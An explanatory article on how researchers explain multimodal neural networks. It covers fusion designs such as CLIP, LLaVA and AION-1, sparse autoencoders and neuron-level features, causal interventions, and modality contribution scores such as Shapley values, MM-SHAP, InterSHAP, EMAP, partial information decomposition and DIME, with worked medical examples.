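# Feature-level explanation of multimodal models: how they represent and combine their inputs

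## What does it mean to explain a model that takes several kinds of input?

A multimodal model takes in more than one kind of data. Each kind, such as images, text, sound, DNA sequence or a star's brightness in a given colour, is called a modality. Examples of multimodal models include a chatbot that answers questions about a photograph, a hospital system that predicts a diagnosis from a scan and a doctor's notes, and an astronomy model that estimates a galaxy's distance from its picture and measured brightness. Nearly all current multimodal models are neural networks, which turn their input into long lists of numbers and transform those lists through many layers. Training sets the network's weights automatically, without recording what each weight is for. Explaining such a model means working out which information an output depended on and what the network computed from it.

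Having several modalities makes a model harder to explain. *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* (Agarwal, 2025) describes a clinical model that predicts pneumonia from a chest X-ray and the accompanying notes. An ordinary explanation method, run on each input separately, highlights hazy areas of lung in the X-ray and the word "cough" in the notes. Both highlights look sensible to a doctor. A model that combined the two inputs would produce them, but a model that relied on the word "cough" alone might too, because that word often accompanies pneumonia in the training records.

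Modalities can also combine in different ways. In *A Vision for Multisensory Intelligence*, Liang (2026) distinguishes redundant information (a smile during an obviously funny joke), unique information (a medical sensor that measures something the others do not) and synergistic information, which appears only when the modalities come together. The example of synergy is sarcasm, which is conveyed by a mismatch between the words and the speaker's manner, so highlighting each modality separately cannot represent it.

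### One image and its caption in three designs

A multimodal model might receive a photograph of a dog on a beach with the caption "a dog on the sand". Encoders, networks that each specialise in one modality (kind of input), first turn the picture and the caption into numbers. A typical image encoder cuts the picture into small squares called patches and computes a vector, a list of numbers, for each. For the caption, a tokenizer splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and a lookup table supplies a starting vector for each. A vector that represents an input or a piece of one is called an embedding. The network combines information from the two modalities in a stage called fusion, and designs differ mainly in where this stage happens.

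CLIP, a model from OpenAI, hardly combines its inputs at all. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet. Each encoder ends in a matrix multiplication that yields one embedding for the whole image or caption, and both embeddings have the same number of dimensions. For a batch of N pairs, training computes the cosine similarity of all N × N image–caption combinations, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. It then adjusts the weights to raise the scores of the N true pairs and lower those of the N² − N mismatches. With batches of 32,768 pairs, each step compared about a billion combinations.

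CLIP gives the dog photograph and its caption similar embeddings, and it outputs only how similar they are. To classify a picture, a user embeds the names of the candidate classes as text and picks the one closest to the picture's embedding. Radford and colleagues used this method to match the accuracy of a standard image classifier on the ImageNet benchmark, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled images that classifier was trained on. Because CLIP combines image and text only in the final similarity score, that score can depend only on information already in the two embeddings.

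Models that write text about images work differently. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced LLaVA, which multiplies the patch vectors from CLIP's image encoder by one trainable matrix to give them the same length as a language model's word embeddings. The resulting visual tokens join the word tokens in a single sequence. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 × 896 pixels into a 64 × 64 grid of 4,096 patches, then averages neighbouring patch vectors to reduce the grid to 16 × 16, so 256 visual tokens enter the language model. The Qwen models use a small network to merge each block of four adjacent patch vectors into one token, as the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes. In their successor, visual tokens from several layers of the image encoder also enter at several layers of the language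 model, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025).

The tokens then pass through layers of attention, an operation that updates each token's vector with a weighted mix of the vectors at other positions. This is how word tokens take in information from image patches. The model outputs only text. The *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that handles its tokens in one stream. Training ignores the model's predictions at the visual positions, so it learns to produce only words, such as the caption about the dog.

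A language model needs surprisingly little adjustment to take images as input. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) paired three language models with three image encoders, froze all of them and trained only the small network connecting them. An automated judge gave the resulting captions an average of 6.0 out of 10, against 8.5 for a fully trained model of similar size. They also compared the internal vectors of visual tokens with vectors that the language model computes for words in real sentences. Across 15 models, an automated judge found that the nearest words fitted the image for 68% of visual tokens, though its standard was fairly generous, since a word could count if it named something elsewhere in the picture.

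A third design puts every modality through one network from the start. Parker, Lanusse and colleagues (2025) trained AION-1, a transformer (the attention-based type of network behind language models), on 39 types of astronomical data. The data come from more than 200 million observations of stars, galaxies and quasars, and include images, spectra (light split by wavelength) and single measurements such as brightness. Tokenizers built for each kind of data convert it into discrete codes. A brightness value, for instance, goes into one of 1,024 bins that each hold an equal share of the training data. Each input token's vector is the sum of three parts that encode its value, its position, and the modality and instrument it came from.

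Parker and colleagues train the network to predict hidden tokens of an object from its other tokens, whatever data types they come from. If a galaxy has both an image and a spectrum, the network therefore practices predicting one from the other. An astronomer can later feed in any subset of the data, average the output vectors into one embedding and fit a small predictor on top, without a separate fusion module.

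In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) trained 457 models and found no inherent advantage for late fusion, which uses a separate image encoder. Early fusion did better at small model sizes. The choice still matters for explanation, because a separate encoder provides a stage at which researchers can study the image's vectors while they contain information from the image alone. In AION-1, by contrast, modalities that enter together start to mix at the first attention layer.

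### Three levels of explanation

Suppose a model answers "yes" to the question "Is the dog wet?" about the beach photograph. One kind of explanation gives each modality a score, for example 70% for the image and 30% for the question. These modality-level contributions are compact but don't show what in the image mattered. A finer explanation scores pieces of the input, such as the patches showing the dog's coat and the word "wet". A third kind identifies what the network computed internally from those pieces, perhaps a pattern in a middle layer's values that appears when any photograph shows matted fur.

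The literature uses "feature" both for parts of the input and for patterns inside the model. Agarwal describes methods that highlight "input features", meaning pixels or words, while Anthropic (2025) defines features as "interpretable building blocks that the model uses in its computations". The two kinds of feature don't match one to one, since one patch may activate dozens of internal patterns and one pattern may respond to patches that share no pixels. It is clearer to call a patch, a word or a table column an *input part* and to keep *internal feature* for a pattern in the model's own numbers. A *within-modality feature* is an internal feature that responds to a pattern in one modality, such as a texture in images, and a *shared feature* is one that becomes active for the same concept in more than one modality.

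*MultiViz* (Liang, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the third level helps people by asking them to guess a model's output from explanations of increasing depth. On questions about images, people who saw only importance weights within each modality guessed correctly 55% of the time. Adding links between words and image regions raised this to 65%. Showing which input parts activated the model's most important internal features did not help by itself (62%), but adding other examples that activated the same features raised accuracy to 72%, and also showing how the model weighted those features raised it to 82%. Only three people saw each version, so the differences between individual steps are uncertain. Accuracy also rose overall in the two other tasks, which involved film genres and sentiment.

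### Concepts as directions

The activations of a network layer are the numbers it computes for a given input, and they form a vector. To find internal features, most work in the field assumes the linear representation hypothesis, that this vector is a linear combination of features that correspond to high-level concepts. Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026) state the hypothesis for embeddings in *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders*. Under this hypothesis, each concept has a fixed direction, and the activation for the beach photograph is roughly some amount of the "dog" direction plus some amount of the "sand" direction. There is good evidence for this for particular concepts, including refusal in language models and facial characteristics in images, but it is still an assumption that every concept works this way.

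Concepts often do not seem to have their own neurons, where a neuron is a single number in the vector. The standard example, cited by Anthropic (2023), is a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds both to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, while one that responds to a single concept is called monosemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction. This works as long as few concepts occur at once, but each neuron then takes part in representing several concepts.

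A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that tries to recover those directions from the activations. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, set out the version in widest use here, the TopK SAE. For an activation *x* of *d* numbers and a dictionary of *n* directions, with *n* usually much larger than *d*, it computes

z = TopK(E(x − b))

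x̂ = Dz + b

loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

The encoder subtracts a learned offset b from the activation, then multiplies by the matrix E to give each of the *n* directions a score. TopK keeps the K largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The directions are the columns of the decoder matrix D. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of these columns, weighted by the remaining scores, plus b. The loss is the squared distance between the activation and x̂, and training adjusts E, D and b to make it small over many inputs.

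As a toy example, let the activation for the beach photograph be (3.2, 2, 4), with four directions, K = 2 and b = 0.

| Concept | Row of E | Score | After TopK | Direction in D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| car | (1, 0, −0.75) | 0.2 | 0 | (1, 0, 0) |
| sand | (0, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 | (0, 1, 0) |
| snow | (−4/3, 0, 1) | −0.27 | 0 | (0, 0, 1) |
| dog | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 5.12 | 5.12 | (0.6, 0, 0.8) |

The reconstruction is 2 × (0, 1, 0) + 5.12 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) = (3.072, 2, 4.096), and the loss is 0.128² + 0.096² ≈ 0.026. The first neuron is polysemantic, since both cars and dogs raise its activation, but the SAE's dog feature is active and its car feature is not. The SAE is trained without labels, and people add the names in the first column afterwards by looking at the inputs that activate each direction most.

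Earlier SAEs had no fixed K and instead added a penalty on the total size of the scores, which also shrank the scores worth keeping. TopK avoids that and lets the researcher set the number of active features directly. However, *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) found that features close to the cutoff, especially rare ones, can drop out when someone rewords a text without changing its meaning. A low loss also doesn't prove that the directions mean anything, since an SAE with an unlimited dictionary and K = 1 could reconstruct every activation perfectly by storing a separate direction for each. In practice, the loss is never zero. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the reconstructions of an SAE with 16 million directions, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing power. SAEs on CLIP-style embeddings also tend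 to learn separate features for images and text.

Researchers disagree about whether interpreting a model requires a second network, such as an SAE. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that the neurons in a language model's MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process one token at a time, form as sparse a set of features as an SAE does. In October 2026 Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for Inception v1's hard-to-interpret neurons, and that its late layers had fixable design problems. With ordinary architectural improvements, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, made the technical case for interpreting language models through their neurons. Shone and Dunlap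 (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons add to the output rather than what makes them fire, and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer.

The pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, replied with measurements on 23 open models. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but a larger number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. This is evidence that large models are not easy to interpret, but it doesn't show that their individual neurons are muddled.

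The idea of directions still applies even if neurons are the right unit of explanation, because each MLP neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the model's running activations. The argument for neurons does not directly apply to CLIP's embeddings, because their coordinates are outputs of a matrix multiplication rather than MLP neurons.

### Which methods test causes

A *probe* is a simple predictor, often linear, that a researcher trains to read some property from a model's activations. The small predictors that astronomers fit on AION-1's embeddings are probes. If a probe succeeds, the information is present in an accessible form, but the model may not use it.

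*Ablation* removes or neutralises a whole modality, an input part, a neuron or an internal feature, and measures how the output changes. The method therefore works at all three levels. The results depend on what replaces the missing piece, because a blank image or a vector of zeros may be unlike anything the model processed in training.

In *activation patching*, a researcher copies the activations at one place in the model from the run on the dog photograph into a run on another photograph, such as one of a cat. If the answer switches from "cat" to "dog", those activations carry the information that decided the answer.

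*Steering* adds a chosen direction to a model's activations to test whether the output changes as expected. The direction can come from an SAE, labelled examples or a single neuron. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons steer language models about as well as trained methods.

Ablation, patching and steering are interventions that test causes, whereas probes and maps of attention weights do not. Masking a region with high attention, for example, may leave the prediction unchanged. Ablation tests whether the model needed what was removed to produce a given output, while steering can show that a direction is able to change the output even if the model seldom uses it on ordinary inputs.

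Agarwal doubted in 2025 that such interventions would carry over to multimodal models, because separate encoders have no shared neurons to compare, and because changing one modality's activations after fusion may disturb the joint representation unpredictably. The first problem applies to CLIP, but much less to Gemma 3's language model or AION-1, where the same neurons process tokens from every modality. The second applies to any model that fuses its inputs, and only experiments on particular models can show how serious it is.

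## What do modality-level contribution scores show, and what do they hide?

Most modality-level contribution scores are computed by ablating a whole modality, which directly tests for the shortcut in Agarwal's pneumonia example. If the predicted probability stays the same when the X-ray is swapped for any other patient's, the model isn't using the X-rays, even if a heatmap of the lungs looks sensible.

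### From accuracy to Shapley values

Suppose a model diagnoses a disease from a tissue image and a doctor's note. The test set has ten patients, five of them ill. Three of the ill patients have a warning sign in the image only, and the other two have one in the note only. Four of the healthy patients have no sign, and the fifth has one in both inputs. The model diagnoses the disease if it detects a sign in either input, and it treats a missing input as one without a sign.

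| Input | Ill patients it gets right | Healthy patients it gets right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0.5 |
| Image | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.7 |
| Text (the note) | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.6 |
| Both | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.9 |

Removing the image from the full model lowers accuracy by 0.3 (from 0.9 to 0.6), and removing the text lowers it by 0.2. These drops add up to 0.5, which is more than the 0.4 that the two inputs contribute together. If we instead start with neither input and add one, accuracy rises by only 0.2 for the image and 0.1 for the text.

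The Shapley value, an idea from cooperative game theory, averages over every order in which the inputs could arrive. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* (2026) gives the general formula for modality j among p modalities:

φⱼ = Σ_S [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

Here S runs over all subsets of the other modalities, and v(S) is the value of having only the modalities in S, usually the model's predictive performance. With two modalities there are only two orders, so:

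image: ½ (0.7 − 0.5) + ½ (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.25

text: ½ (0.6 − 0.5) + ½ (0.9 − 0.7) = 0.15

These do add up to 0.4. The interaction is what remains of the gain after subtracting the separate gains: 0.9 − 0.7 − 0.6 + 0.5 = 0.1. Shapley values hide it by giving half to each modality, so the image's 0.25 is 0.2 from the image alone plus 0.05 from the interaction.

The positive interaction here comes entirely from the healthy patient with two warning signs, so it is not evidence of reasoning across modalities. Each input alone causes a false alarm for that patient, and the two together still cause only one. Interactions can also be negative. If the image alone, the text alone and the two together all gave an accuracy of 0.9, removing either one would not lower accuracy, so both would look useless. Their Shapley values would be 0.2 each, with an interaction of −0.4.

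### The same scores from different evidence

The example doesn't specify what the warning sign in the image is. Suppose model A detects an abnormal tissue texture, and model B detects a small mark that one of the hospital's scanners leaves in the corner. If that scanner produced the four images with the abnormal texture and no others, the two models give the same answer for every patient in all four conditions, because removing the image removes both the texture and the mark. Their four accuracies, Shapley values and interaction are therefore identical, and no other formula applied to those outputs could distinguish the models.

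At a second hospital whose scanner marks every image, model B would diagnose everyone as ill, and its accuracy on similar patients would fall to 0.5, while model A's would stay at 0.9. Telling the two models apart beforehand requires changing part of the image, such as erasing the mark and leaving the tissue alone.

In *Which Modality Decides?*, Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to label chest X-ray studies as normal or abnormal, and planted a hospital marker in 6% of the images as a giveaway for "abnormal". Their method, Counterfactual Modality Attribution (CMA), edits an input until the prediction changes, then uses the edited image and text in place of missing ones. On average, the text accounted for 72% of the attribution without the marker, and the image accounted for 78% when the model followed the marker. The shift was large enough for one threshold to flag every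 marker case they evaluated with no false alarms, though each group had at most ten inputs.

Removing a marker from the image in one example changed the prediction from abnormal to normal, showing that the marker was responsible. The image's large share alone had not revealed this. Hasić and colleagues' method also flagged the shortcut because it was rare. The method looks for predictions that are unusual for the model, so they warn that it may miss common shortcuts. Performance gains in science have the same limitation as the image's share. If adding images improves AION-1's estimates of galaxy distances, that alone does not identify what in the images helped.

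### Measuring outputs instead of accuracy

Accuracy depends on the labels as well as the model, and *MM-SHAP* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2022) gives two reasons not to use it to measure a modality's contribution. First, if a model relies heavily on an image but still answers wrongly, removing the image doesn't lower accuracy. Second, some models judge whether an image and a caption match. Given a picture of a dog with a caption about a cat, a good model answers "no match". It will probably give the same answer when the picture is blank, so the picture's contribution is measured as zero even though the model used it.

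MM-SHAP measures how much each input contributes to the model's output, such as the probability of a match, whether or not that output is correct. It treats each word token and image patch as a separate player and estimates its Shapley value by masking random subsets. The text's share is the sum of the absolute Shapley values of its tokens, divided by the same sum over all tokens and patches. Because absolute values drop the sign, a word that lowers the output counts as much as one that raises it by the same amount.

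Earlier studies had disagreed about whether image–text models rely more on images or on text. Parcalabescu and Frank found that this varied by model. When the models judged matching captions for everyday photographs, the text share was 50% for CLIP, 36% for LXMERT (which mixes the modalities in its attention layers), and between 57% and 64% for four versions of ALBEF. A model's text share could also stay nearly the same when its accuracy fell. LXMERT preferred the true caption 69% of the time on one kind of counting test and 43% of the time on a harder version, but its text share differed by only a percentage point.

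Stable scores can still be wrong. Hasić and colleagues trained one classifier on a task where the correct answer depended only on the image, and another on a task where it depended only on the text. MM-SHAP ranked the correct modality first for 97% of inputs in the text-only case, but for only 28% in the image-only case, where it gave the text 55% of the credit on average. Part of the cause may be that MM-SHAP adds absolute values, so small fluctuations over many tokens accumulate instead of cancelling out.

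### InterSHAP and the interaction between modalities

MM-SHAP has no separate term for interaction. Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models*, introduced InterSHAP to supply one. It masks whole modalities and computes the Shapley interaction index for each pair:

φᵢⱼ = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 2)! / (2 (M − 1)!) ] × [ f(S ∪ {i, j}) − f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S ∪ {j}) + f(S) ]

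M is the number of modalities, f is the model's output, and S runs over the subsets that contain neither i nor j. With two modalities, this term is half of the interaction in the worked example, and it is counted twice, once for (i, j) and once for (j, i). A modality's own contribution is its Shapley value minus its interactions. InterSHAP averages each term over the dataset, takes absolute values, and reports the interactions as a share of the total.

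Measuring the interaction in the model's output instead of its accuracy can even reverse the interaction's sign. In the ten-patient example, the model diagnoses the disease in 0% of patients when given neither input, 40% when given the image, 30% when given the text and 60% when given both. The interaction in its output is 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.3 + 0 = −0.1, while the interaction in its accuracy was +0.1. For the output, InterSHAP would be 0.1 / (0.4 + 0.3 + 0.1) = 12.5%. InterSHAP again drops the sign, so the percentage doesn't show whether the inputs overlap or strengthen each other.

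Wenderoth and colleagues tested InterSHAP on synthetic data built from XOR, a logical rule that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Each of the 20,000 samples had two modalities of about 100 numbers. In one dataset, one modality contained all the information needed to determine the output, and in another, both were needed. They first applied the score to the XOR rule itself, for which the correct score is known, and then to trained neural networks.

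| Dataset | XOR rule | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| All information in one modality (no synergy) | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Information only in the combination (pure synergy) | 99.7% | 98.0% |
| Same information in both modalities | – | 38.6% |
| No information | – | 57.8% |

The first two rows are strong evidence that the calculation works for two modalities. The last row shows that the score ignores accuracy, since the network could only guess but more than half of its behaviour still came from interactions. For three and four modalities, the pure-synergy score fell to 89% and 64%. The networks learned those tasks less well, and the rule required less synergy because a 1 in two modalities was enough to determine the answer. Wenderoth and colleagues could not rule out that InterSHAP also contributed to the decline.

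### Removing interactions with EMAP

In *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, Hessel and Lee (2020) proposed empirical multimodally-additive projection (EMAP). It replaces a model's predictions with the closest predictions that can be made by adding a text-only score to an image-only score. If performance stays the same, the model did not need interactions between text and image to achieve it.

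The procedure runs the model on every combination of the N texts and N images in a test set, including mismatched ones. For the i-th pair, the new prediction is:

f̂(tᵢ, vᵢ) = (average of f over all images, with text tᵢ) + (average of f over all texts, with image vᵢ) − (average of f over all N² combinations)

If a score above 0.5 counts as a diagnosis of illness, EMAP leaves all ten patients' diagnoses unchanged. A patient with a sign only in the image gets 1 + 0.4 − 0.58 = 0.82, and one with no sign gets 0.4 + 0.3 − 0.58 = 0.12. Accuracy stays at 0.9, so by EMAP's standard none of it comes from interaction, although the Shapley calculation put the interaction at 0.1. The results differ because EMAP applies the threshold after adding the inputs' separate contributions, so the rule "ill if either input has a sign" counts as additive.

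Hessel and Lee first checked that EMAP lowers accuracy on tasks that require combining the two inputs. On synthetic data that required multiplying them, it reduced a neural network's accuracy from 99% to 54%, close to chance. On VQA 2.0, a set of questions about images, which its designers balanced so that answering would require the image, LXMERT's accuracy fell from 70% to 41%.

They then turned to seven classification tasks using image–text posts from Instagram, Twitter and Reddit. In six of them, applying EMAP caused essentially no loss in performance. One of the six was a Twitter sentiment task on which the best interactive model reached 80.9% accuracy, against 76.1% for a linear model that added the modalities' contributions. With interactions between image and text removed, the better model still scored 80.7%, so nearly all of its advantage came from processing each modality better.

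EMAP describes a fixed model on a fixed dataset, as Hessel and Lee say. The tasks themselves may still need cross-modal reasoning, and a better model might find interactions that theirs missed.

### Information in the data and in the model

Partial information decomposition (PID) starts from the data. It measures the information that two modalities X₁ and X₂ provide about a label Y, meaning how much they reduce uncertainty about it, in bits. The total consists of redundant information R, unique information U₁ and U₂, and synergistic information S:

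I(X₁, X₂; Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

I(X₁; Y) = R + U₁

I(X₂; Y) = R + U₂

Researchers can estimate the left-hand sides, but that leaves three equations for four unknowns. Subtracting the second and third from the first gives only S − R. *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026) makes the same point about training losses. The losses of two single-modality models and a joint model give synergy minus redundancy, but not either quantity separately. An interaction near zero can therefore mean that the modalities barely interact, or that large amounts of redundancy and synergy cancel out.

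Separating redundancy from synergy requires a further assumption. *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) uses a definition that keeps each modality's relationship with the label fixed but lets the relationship between the modalities vary. Synergy is the information the modalities together provide about the label, minus the least they could provide under that constraint. If the label is the XOR of two fair coin flips, each flip alone provides no information but the two together determine the label, so there is one bit of synergy. If the label is 1 only when both flips are 1, each flip alone provides 0.31 bits and the two together provide 0.81. The definition then gives 0.31 bits of redundancy, 0.5 bits of synergy and no information unique to either flip.

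Other definitions can give different values for the same data, as *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026) notes. A change of coordinates can also change the values. When Liang and colleagues described the same points by angle and distance instead of horizontal and vertical position, the total information stayed the same but the decomposition changed drastically. *Explainable Multimodal Regression via Information Decomposition* (Ma and Yu, 2025) obtains a unique decomposition by training a model's internal representations to follow a Gaussian distribution, for which the calculation is tractable.

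Estimation adds further error on complex data. Liang and colleagues generated a dataset with about 0.56 bits of pure synergy, but their two estimators gave 0.14 and 0.15 bits, plus some redundancy that was not in the data. Synergy was still the largest component in both estimates, so the ranking of the components is more trustworthy than their size. On real datasets the results were mostly plausible. Synergy was the largest component for sarcasm detection and for questions about images, and on four of six datasets the largest component matched the one human annotators chose.

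PID calculated with true labels describes the dataset and requires no model. Liang and colleagues also replaced the labels with a model's predictions, so that the calculation described the model's behaviour on that dataset. *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) likewise uses the model's own output probabilities. Label-based and prediction-based results can disagree because a dataset may contain synergy that a model fails to learn. When Liang and colleagues compared ten kinds of model, synergy was the hardest component to capture.

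| Score | What it compares | True labels needed? | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values of accuracy | Accuracy with different sets of modalities | Yes | The model on a labelled dataset |
| MM-SHAP | Outputs with input parts masked | No | The model |
| InterSHAP | Outputs with whole modalities masked | No | The model |
| EMAP | Performance with and without interactions | Yes | The model on a labelled dataset |
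| PID on true labels | Information about the label | Yes | The data |
| PID on predictions | Information about the model's output | No | The model on a dataset |

### What the scores have found in medicine

Contribution scores are most useful when a model relies on one modality and neglects the other. Gapp, Tappeiner and colleagues (2025), in *What are you looking at?*, examined medical models by masking one image patch, word or table entry at a time. They added up the resulting changes in output for each modality and scaled the totals to sum to 1. One task was to predict when head and neck cancer would return, from a CT-based outline of the tumour and a table of patient data. A model with a transformer as its image encoder scored 0.00 for the image and 1.00 for the table, so it was ignoring the image. It ranked 61% of patient pairs in the right order, compared with 68% for the same type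 of image encoder on its own. The image therefore contained useful information that the combined model had failed to learn. With a different image encoder, the scores were 0.65 for the image and 0.35 for the table, and the model ranked 71% of pairs correctly.

In the chest X-ray task, models identified diseases from an image and a report. The results show that a large contribution is not necessarily useful. The table gives performance as AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

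| Model | Image : text contribution | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Image alone (ResNet) | – | 0.677 |
| Text alone (small network) | – | 0.921 |
| The two combined | 0.59 : 0.41 | 0.892 |
| Image transformer with a language model | 0.13 : 0.87 | 0.966 |

In the third row, the image affected the output more than the text did, but the combined model did worse than the text alone. The best model got most of its signal from the report, so a designer who aimed for balanced contributions would have picked a worse one.

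Wenderoth and colleagues applied InterSHAP to two medical datasets. The first had RNA and protein measurements from 7,132 blood-forming cells, which networks sorted into four types. Interactions between the modalities made up 1.9% of the behaviour of a network that combined them at the start, and 0.4% for one that combined them at the end. RNA mattered most for the two common cell types, but the average hid that predictions of the two rare types depended much more on interactions. EMAP detected no interactions, probably because the rare types hardly affect overall performance.

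The second dataset, MIMIC-III, contains intensive care records. Interactions accounted for 11–12% of two models' behaviour when they predicted mortality, and for 1% and 7% when they predicted a group of diagnoses. Nobody knows the correct figures for these datasets, so the comparison with other scores is the only check.

PID gave different results for two cancers. For lower-grade glioma, a brain tumour, Liang and colleagues found that almost all the information about the outcome was unique to the genomic data. For pancreatic cancer, the largest component was synergy between the genomic data and the tissue images, at 0.15 bits, compared with 0.06 bits unique to the images and 0.08 bits unique to the genomic data. These results could help a hospital decide whether a combined model is worth building, but they don't identify which genes or tissue patterns are involved.

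### Scores for single predictions

An average over a dataset may not describe any individual patient, so several methods score one prediction at a time. InterSHAP has such a version, but it is noisier. On the pure-synergy data, its scores for the trained network averaged 86%, with a standard deviation of 12 points, compared with 98% for the dataset as a whole.

Yang, Wang and Hu (2025), in *Efficient Quantification of Multimodal Interaction at Sample Level*, extended PID to single samples. In a single sample, the information from one input can be negative, when it points towards the wrong label, and redundancy then has no obvious meaning. They therefore wrote each modality's information as how surprising the input is in general minus how surprising it is given the label, both of which are positive. Redundancy is the smaller of the two modalities' first terms minus the smaller of their second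 terms. Averaged over samples, the scores closely matched the known values for simple logical rules, though this tests the averages more than the individual scores.

For models that produce text, the score can vary from word to word. *Dr. SHAP-AV* (2026) computes the contribution of every sound and video feature to each token a speech recognition system outputs. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) measures how far the text pushes a model towards the answer it would give without the image. It averages the Shapley values within each modality, since an input may have many more image tokens than words. The method doesn't treat an image's agreement with the text-only answer as evidence that the model used the image properly. This is stricter than MM-SHAP, which would count any effect of the image as a contribution.

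### Cost, access and missing inputs

Modality-level scores are easy to compute. With two modalities, an exact calculation needs only four runs of the model per input and no access to weights or activations, though ten modalities would require 1,024 runs. MM-SHAP took 2 to 15 seconds per image–caption pair on an old graphics card. CMA is slower, at 45 to 71 seconds, because it generates edited inputs, but Hasić and colleagues could use it on a commercial model that returned only answer probabilities. On 47 dermatology cases, the text's average share of the contribution rose from 30% for the shortest case descriptions to 53% for the longest.

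As with any ablation, these scores depend on what replaces the missing modality. Another patient's scan is less unfamiliar to the model than a blank image, but swapping it in creates contradictory pairs, such as a child's X-ray with an 80-year-old's notes. EMAP also relies on such pairs. Mask size can matter too. Gapp and colleagues had to hide an eighth of the CT volume at a time to cover enough of the tumour, and they note that very small masks make images look less important than they are.

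*MultiModN* (Swamy, Satayeva and colleagues, 2023) describes a subtler problem with medical data. Doctors order fewer scans for patients who seem less ill. If the training data contain blank placeholders for missing scans, a model can learn that a blank means a mild case. Blanking out a scan to measure its contribution would then give the model false information instead of removing information.

Corrupting an input is another option, and it can produce negative contributions. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) computed Shapley values of accuracy for nine models that process video, audio and text. Text contributed most in all nine. Audio had a negative value in six, meaning that accuracy was lower on average with intact audio than with corrupted audio. An input with a negative contribution can still interact usefully with other inputs. On one video task in *Lluna* (2026), subtitles had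 a slightly negative contribution overall but positive interactions with both sound and picture.

Finally, masking scores describe a model trained on all its modalities. *Lluna* distinguishes these scores from the effect of retraining without one modality. If a hospital stopped taking a certain scan, a retrained model might recover much of the lost information from blood tests or notes, so performance could drop far less than the scan's contribution score suggests.

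## Which parts of each input carried the evidence?

In the ten-patient example, erasing the scanner's mark would distinguish model B from model A, which no modality-level score could do. Methods that score patches, words or table columns run this kind of test across the whole input.

Methods that mask parts of the input have to sample combinations because there are too many to test. Two whole modalities can be kept or masked in only four combinations, but an image of 196 patches with a note of 20 words has 216 parts and about 10⁶⁵ combinations.

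### From LIME to DIME

The usual starting point is LIME, a method from 2016. To explain one prediction, it masks random sets of the input's parts and runs the model on each altered input. It then fits a linear model that predicts the output from which parts were present, giving more weight to altered inputs that are closer to the original. Each part's coefficient is its score, which is positive if the part supported the prediction. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the definition of "close" is a modelling assumption, and different weightings give different scores. One weighting gives Shapley values.

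LIME doesn't show whether a part of the input mattered by itself or only together with the other modality. *DIME* (Lyu, Liang and colleagues, 2022) separates the two. In the paper's example, LXMERT receives a photograph and the question "What is the table made of?", and answers "glass". LIME highlights parts of the table but also a glass bottle. DIME produces two maps. The first shows what the image contributed regardless of the question, and highlights the bottle, a wine glass and the table. The second shows what the image contributed through its interaction with the question, and highlights only the table.

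DIME first splits the model's output for an input into two pieces. The first is the sum of an image-only score and a text-only score, calculated with the same averages as EMAP. The second is the remainder, which is the interaction between image and text. DIME then applies LIME to each piece twice, once masking parts of the image and once masking parts of the text, so every prediction gets four explanations.

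Lyu and colleagues checked this on synthetic data with known answers. Each input had two lists of ten numbers, and the label depended on the sum of all twenty plus the products of matching pairs. DIME's scores had a correlation of 0.98 with the true separate contributions and about 0.95 with the true interactions. Ordinary LIME mixed the two, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.70 for each. On real photographs, changing the question barely changed DIME's image-only map but changed the interaction map a lot. The synthetic test is better evidence, because the image-only score is defined so that it doesn't depend on the question, which almost guaranteed that the image-only map would stay the same.

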